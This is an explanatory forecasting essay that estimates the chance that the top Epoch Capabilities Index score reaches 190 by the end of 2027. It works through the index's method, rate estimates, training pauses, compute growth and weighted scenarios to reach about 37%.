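A forecast about AI at the end of 2027 can be checked in little more than a year, decades sooner than one about 2050. One such forecast is whether the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, will reach 190 by 31 December 2027. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. At 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace, the record would be about 187 at the deadline. The trend alone falls slightly short of 190, so fairly small differences in the other evidence could decide the forecast.

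### How 41 benchmarks become one number

Ho and colleagues start from a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks by June 2026. Even if two models have no benchmark in common, we can compare them through other models that have scores on both models' benchmarks.

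The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the formula's predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. That 20-point gain took almost 14 months, and a score of 190 would require two more gains of the same size.

High ECI scores are hard to measure because strong models get nearly the same results on a benchmark that is too easy for them. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15 per ECI point. A model at 150 scores 18%, one at 170 scores 82%, one at 185 scores 97.7% and one at 190 scores 98.9%, so the last two are nearly impossible to tell apart. If 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, even a perfect model gets only 95%, which the formula converts to a capability of about 180. To measure 190 well, Epoch AI needs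 benchmarks that are still hard for a model at 180. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet, so the first good results could shift the top of the scale.

When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held at a score of 190, the horizon would be eight doublings above GPT-5's three and a half hours on METR's newer tasks, or about 900 hours. That is more than five months of a person's work. But the conversion is imprecise, since Claude Opus 4.6 scores five points above GPT-5, which implies a horizon of about seven hours, while METR's standard estimate was 12.

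### Evidence that the index already contains

FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, so a forecaster who starts from 167 on that index and then adds GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath record as a further reason for optimism counts FrontierMath twice. Treating most headlines about a new top score as extra evidence would be the same mistake. The index's 41 benchmarks are also not 41 independent pieces of evidence. If the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.5, all 41 together would provide about as much evidence as two independent benchmarks.

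The weighting also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the index, even though the questions stay the same. METR's time horizons are nearly the same evidence again, since the capability scores explained 85% of the variation in their logarithms.

Combining benchmarks reduces noise and limits cherry-picking. Developers may publish only their flattering results, but Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, whatever the outcome. Developers can still train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. That would be a serious problem for a forecast about useful work, but this forecast is about the combined score itself, so gains from such training count too.

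The forecaster first has to settle what would count as a score of 190. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so old scores change. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in the table behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in September's table. Epoch AI may also change the two calibration points, which set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It needs at least four benchmark results to score a model, so a model released in late December 2027 might not have a score by the end of the year. A workable rule is to read the leaderboard on 31 January 2028, count only models released by the end of 2027, and rescale the scores if either calibration point has changed.

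### Which rate, and from which score?

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the rate of AI progress. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The December 2025 version of *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The latest analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year for reasoning models, a trend Epoch AI calls linear, and 6 for other models.

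The higher rates may come partly from their start dates. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line began almost five points above the line for other models. A trend that starts before that date spreads this single jump over the following years, as if it were part of the normal pace. The rate of 14 is better suited to a projection that assumes no second jump.

The starting score matters more. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the frontier at 174, seven points above GPT-6 Astra. If that figure is on the same scale, the frontier is only 16 points short of 190, and thirteen months of progress at 14 points a year would add about 15.

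There are reasons to be cautious about the 174. It is more than five points above the 168.7 that Epoch AI's line gives for the start of December, and none of the 13 record-setting models the line is based on was more than 2.2 points from it. The scale may also have changed. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 in March 2023, while Epoch AI's September table gives 126.2 for the March version and 121.9 for the June version. Either a later refit stretched the scale or someone confused the two versions.

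A record score is also likely to be a little too high, because a leading model is more likely to set the record when error has raised its score. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If three equally capable models had independent errors of that size, the highest of their scores would on average be more than 1.5 points too high. Past records had the same bias, so it hardly affects the trend, but it is a reason not to base a projection on the newest record alone.

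OpenAI's latest model doesn't settle the matter. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work. With the invented slope of 0.15, the 5.2-point gain corresponds to 1.4 ECI points for a model that scores around 50%, and 3.9 for one that scores around 90%. The 9-point gain corresponds to between 2.4 and 6.7. So GPT-6.2 Astra's ECI score could be anywhere from about 168 to 174. Much of what OpenAI advertises is lower cost, less than a third of GPT-6 Astra's on both tests, and the index doesn't measure cost.

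Farmer and Lafond's random walk would start from the newest score, while a fitted line would start lower, leaving out most of that score's lead over the trend. The midpoint, 171.4, is a compromise starting point. Adding 14 points a year gives about 187 at the deadline, the same as the simple projection from September.

### A company that was catching up

Epoch AI's index shows how one company can speed up without the record score rising any faster. So the 1.9-fold speedup that METR found in Anthropic's benchmark scores may not apply to the whole frontier. If it did, the frontier would easily reach 190.

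Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, three points behind GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5, so Anthropic's scores rose at a pace of 22 points a year between the two models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Sonnet 4.5, the pace was under 9 points a year, which implies a 2.6-fold speed-up. If the earlier period instead starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, its pace was 13 points a year and the speed-up is only 1.7-fold. These scores fit well with METR's warning that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

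Over the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5, the record rose at 15 points a year. Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI, which it can't repeat. If Anthropic kept gaining 22 points a year after Fable 5, it would reach 197 by the end of 2027. Its best later model in the September data, Claude Opus 5, came out in July and scored 161.6, slightly below Fable 5, but six weeks is too short a time to show a change of pace.

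Anthropic also measures its models on its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The internal and external data overlap little, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. An acceleration on Anthropic's version would be partly separate evidence, because the tests differ, but a forecaster couldn't assume that the public index would show one of the same size.

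### What the other reports imply here

The UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that recent models were above the earlier trend on its cybersecurity tasks. These tests are useful because the institute runs them itself and because Epoch AI puts most cybersecurity benchmarks in a separate Cyber ECI, not the general one. That also means a model could improve quickly at hacking without gaining much on the general index, so the result raises the odds of a general speed-up only a little.

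Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, and people still supervise the work. The company also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, though this doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration. A large rise in the share of work Claude leads could speed up research a great deal, or it could mean that Claude has taken over tasks that were never slowing research down. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning its ability to speed up the development of new AI. This rating is a company's judgement about risk and adds little to what METR found at Anthropic.

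In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat and draws the opposite conclusion from them. The best ECI score kept rising at its usual rate while those results were flat, so they are no reason to expect the index to stall. But they are evidence against the idea that AI is already making OpenAI's researchers much faster.

Some evidence is relevant to other questions. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. That matters for forecasts about jobs and productivity. But the best model's score would be about equally likely to reach 190 at the end of 2027 whether the share had been 20% or 30%, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

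### Pauses and supply limits, in points

At 14 points a year, a month of progress is about 1.2 points. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, which the Associated Press described as a pause in training them. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra reached customers in November, so the pauses did not keep new OpenAI models off the market for long.

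The index also uses the best model from any company. In June 2026 the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart, so if one company had stopped for two months, the other could have kept raising the record. The pauses matter mainly because they suggest that longer or wider ones have become more likely.

Chips and electricity could slow every company at once. Ho and colleagues' estimates make it possible to say by how much. In their units, capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in training compute, and GPT-5 is 0.84 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those 0.84 units are 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24. Globaia puts the growth of compute at fivefold a year, which would add

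0.168 × ln 5 × 24 ≈ 6.5 points a year.

Better algorithms add 0.297 units, or another 7 points. The total of 13.5 is close to the observed 14, but the agreement is partly luck. Ho and colleagues think algorithms alone could add 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or 2 to 12 points, and they estimated the effect of compute from only three families of older models.

If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the record would be about 3 points lower at the deadline. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms would still add about 7 points a year, as long as researchers had enough compute for their experiments.

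There is little sign of such a stop before 2028. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the year before, according to Fortune (August 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion during 2026, up 77%, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Much of the equipment bought with this money should be available for training in 2027. But chips can't train anything until they are connected to power, so usable compute may grow more slowly than spending.

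### From evidence to weights

We can use the evidence to weigh three scenarios for the next thirteen months, in which progress slows, keeps its current pace or speeds up. The index has clearly changed pace once since March 2023, in 2024. One change in about 45 months suggests a roughly 25% chance of another in the next thirteen. With only one case to go on, 40% is just as defensible, and splitting that evenly between the two kinds of change gives starting weights of 20% slower, 60% unchanged and 20% faster.

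The table's last column gives a rough likelihood ratio against the unchanged scenario. These ratios are illustrative judgements, and another careful forecaster would choose different ones.

| Evidence | Independence from the ECI | Direction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber results | Separate tests, many of the same models | Slightly faster | 1.2 for faster |
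| METR on Anthropic's pace, with the 26% claim | One company; benchmarks may overlap | Faster | 1.5 for faster |
| Naam on OpenAI's research tasks | Different tasks, OpenAI's own records | Slightly against faster | 0.85 for faster |
| Training pauses | Not a test result | Slightly slower | 1.3 for slower |
| Chip orders and power limits | Not a test result | Little effect before 2028 | 1 |
| Firms' adoption of AI | Not a test result | Another question | 1 |

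METR's finding and the 26% claim are in the same row because both concern Anthropic and depend on its records. Their joint ratio is low partly because METR thinks the true speed-up could be as small as 1.3-fold, and partly because Anthropic was behind when it sped up.

Multiplying gives 0.20 × 1.3 = 0.26 for slower, 0.60 for unchanged and 0.20 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 0.85 = 0.31 for faster. Rescaled to total 100%, the weights are about 22%, 51% and 26%. The inputs don't justify that much precision, so the weights can be rounded to 25%, 50% and 25%.

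### The chance in each scenario

An unchanged pace leads to 187, three points short of 190, so we need to estimate how often a projection like this misses by three points. Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record-setting model is 166.2 to 176.4 on 1 January 2027. If both ends of the range keep moving at their latest weekly rates, it will be about 179 to 193 at the end of 2027, with a central value of 184. The upper end is nine points above the central value, which on a bell curve corresponds to a standard deviation of between five and six points. We can round this up to six because the starting score is also uncertain.

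| Scenario | Points a year | Expected best score | Chance of reaching 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 7 | 179 | 3% |
| Unchanged | 14 | 187 | 30% |
| Faster | 23 | 196 | 85% |

The slower rate is what better algorithms might provide if compute stopped growing. The faster rate is about 1.6 times the present pace, close to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project's forecasters inferred from METR's report. This rate assumes that the speed-up has already happened. If the speed-up came only in mid-2027, the expected score would be about 191 and the chance would be a little over half.

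The combined forecast is

0.25 × 3% + 0.50 × 30% + 0.25 × 85% = 37%.

Epoch AI's range already includes some doubt about the slope, so the three scenarios count that doubt twice. If the standard deviation were four instead of six, the chance would fall to about 20% in the unchanged scenario and to almost nothing in the slower one, but rise to about 94% in the faster one. The overall chance would fall to about 34%.

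### Which input matters most

| Change to one input | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Weights of 40/45/15 (slower, unchanged, faster) | 27% |
| Weights of 15/45/40 | 48% |
| Start from Epoch AI's trend line, 168.7 | 26% |
| Start from 174 | 48% |
| Chance of 20% or 40% in the unchanged scenario | 32% or 42% |
| Chance of 70% or 95% in the faster scenario | 33% or 40% |
| Chance of 0% or 10% in the slower scenario | 36% or 39% |

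The starting score matters as much as the question of whether AI is speeding up, and it is far easier to settle. A forecaster can compare the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard with a few older scores to see whether the scale has changed. Two people who arrive at 27% and 48% may think they disagree about AI research when one of them is using an out-of-date starting score.

The two middle rows should be added to the weights with care. If 174 is right and the scale hasn't changed, a record five points above the line is evidence of a speed-up, so both the starting score and the weight on the faster scenario should rise. That would put the forecast somewhat above 50%. A forecaster who thinks the 174 comes from a refit should leave both the score and the weight unchanged.

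### What would change the forecast

The best score on 1 July 2027 will be the most useful single observation. In the unchanged scenario, it should be about 180. The table reweights the scenarios by how well each predicted the score, then projects the last six months with a smaller error, a standard deviation of four points.

| Best score on 1 July 2027 | Revised chance of 190 by the end of the year |
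|---|---|
| 176 | 4% |
| 180 | 27% |
| 184 | 71% |

A result exactly on trend would lower the forecast from 37% to 27%, because much of the 37% depends on a speed-up that should have begun to appear by then. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect when the pace of progress doubled within two or three months, if it doubled for all models and the scores were no noisier than usual. Their method also raised many false alarms, so one very good model in the spring would justify a closer look, and two from different companies would be much better evidence of a speed-up.

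A second company's records could change the forecast as much as a new score. METR or another outside group might find the kind of speed-up at OpenAI or Google DeepMind that METR reported at Anthropic. If that finding were three times as likely in the faster scenario as in the other two, it would raise the forecast to 53%. A new training method that gave scores a one-time lift of almost five points, as reasoning models did in 2024, would raise the forecast to about 57% even if the yearly pace stayed the same.

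The forecast would fall to about 25% if every leading company stopped training for two months, and to 7% if they all stopped for six months. A pause at one company should change it by a few points at most, unless that company is well ahead of the others.
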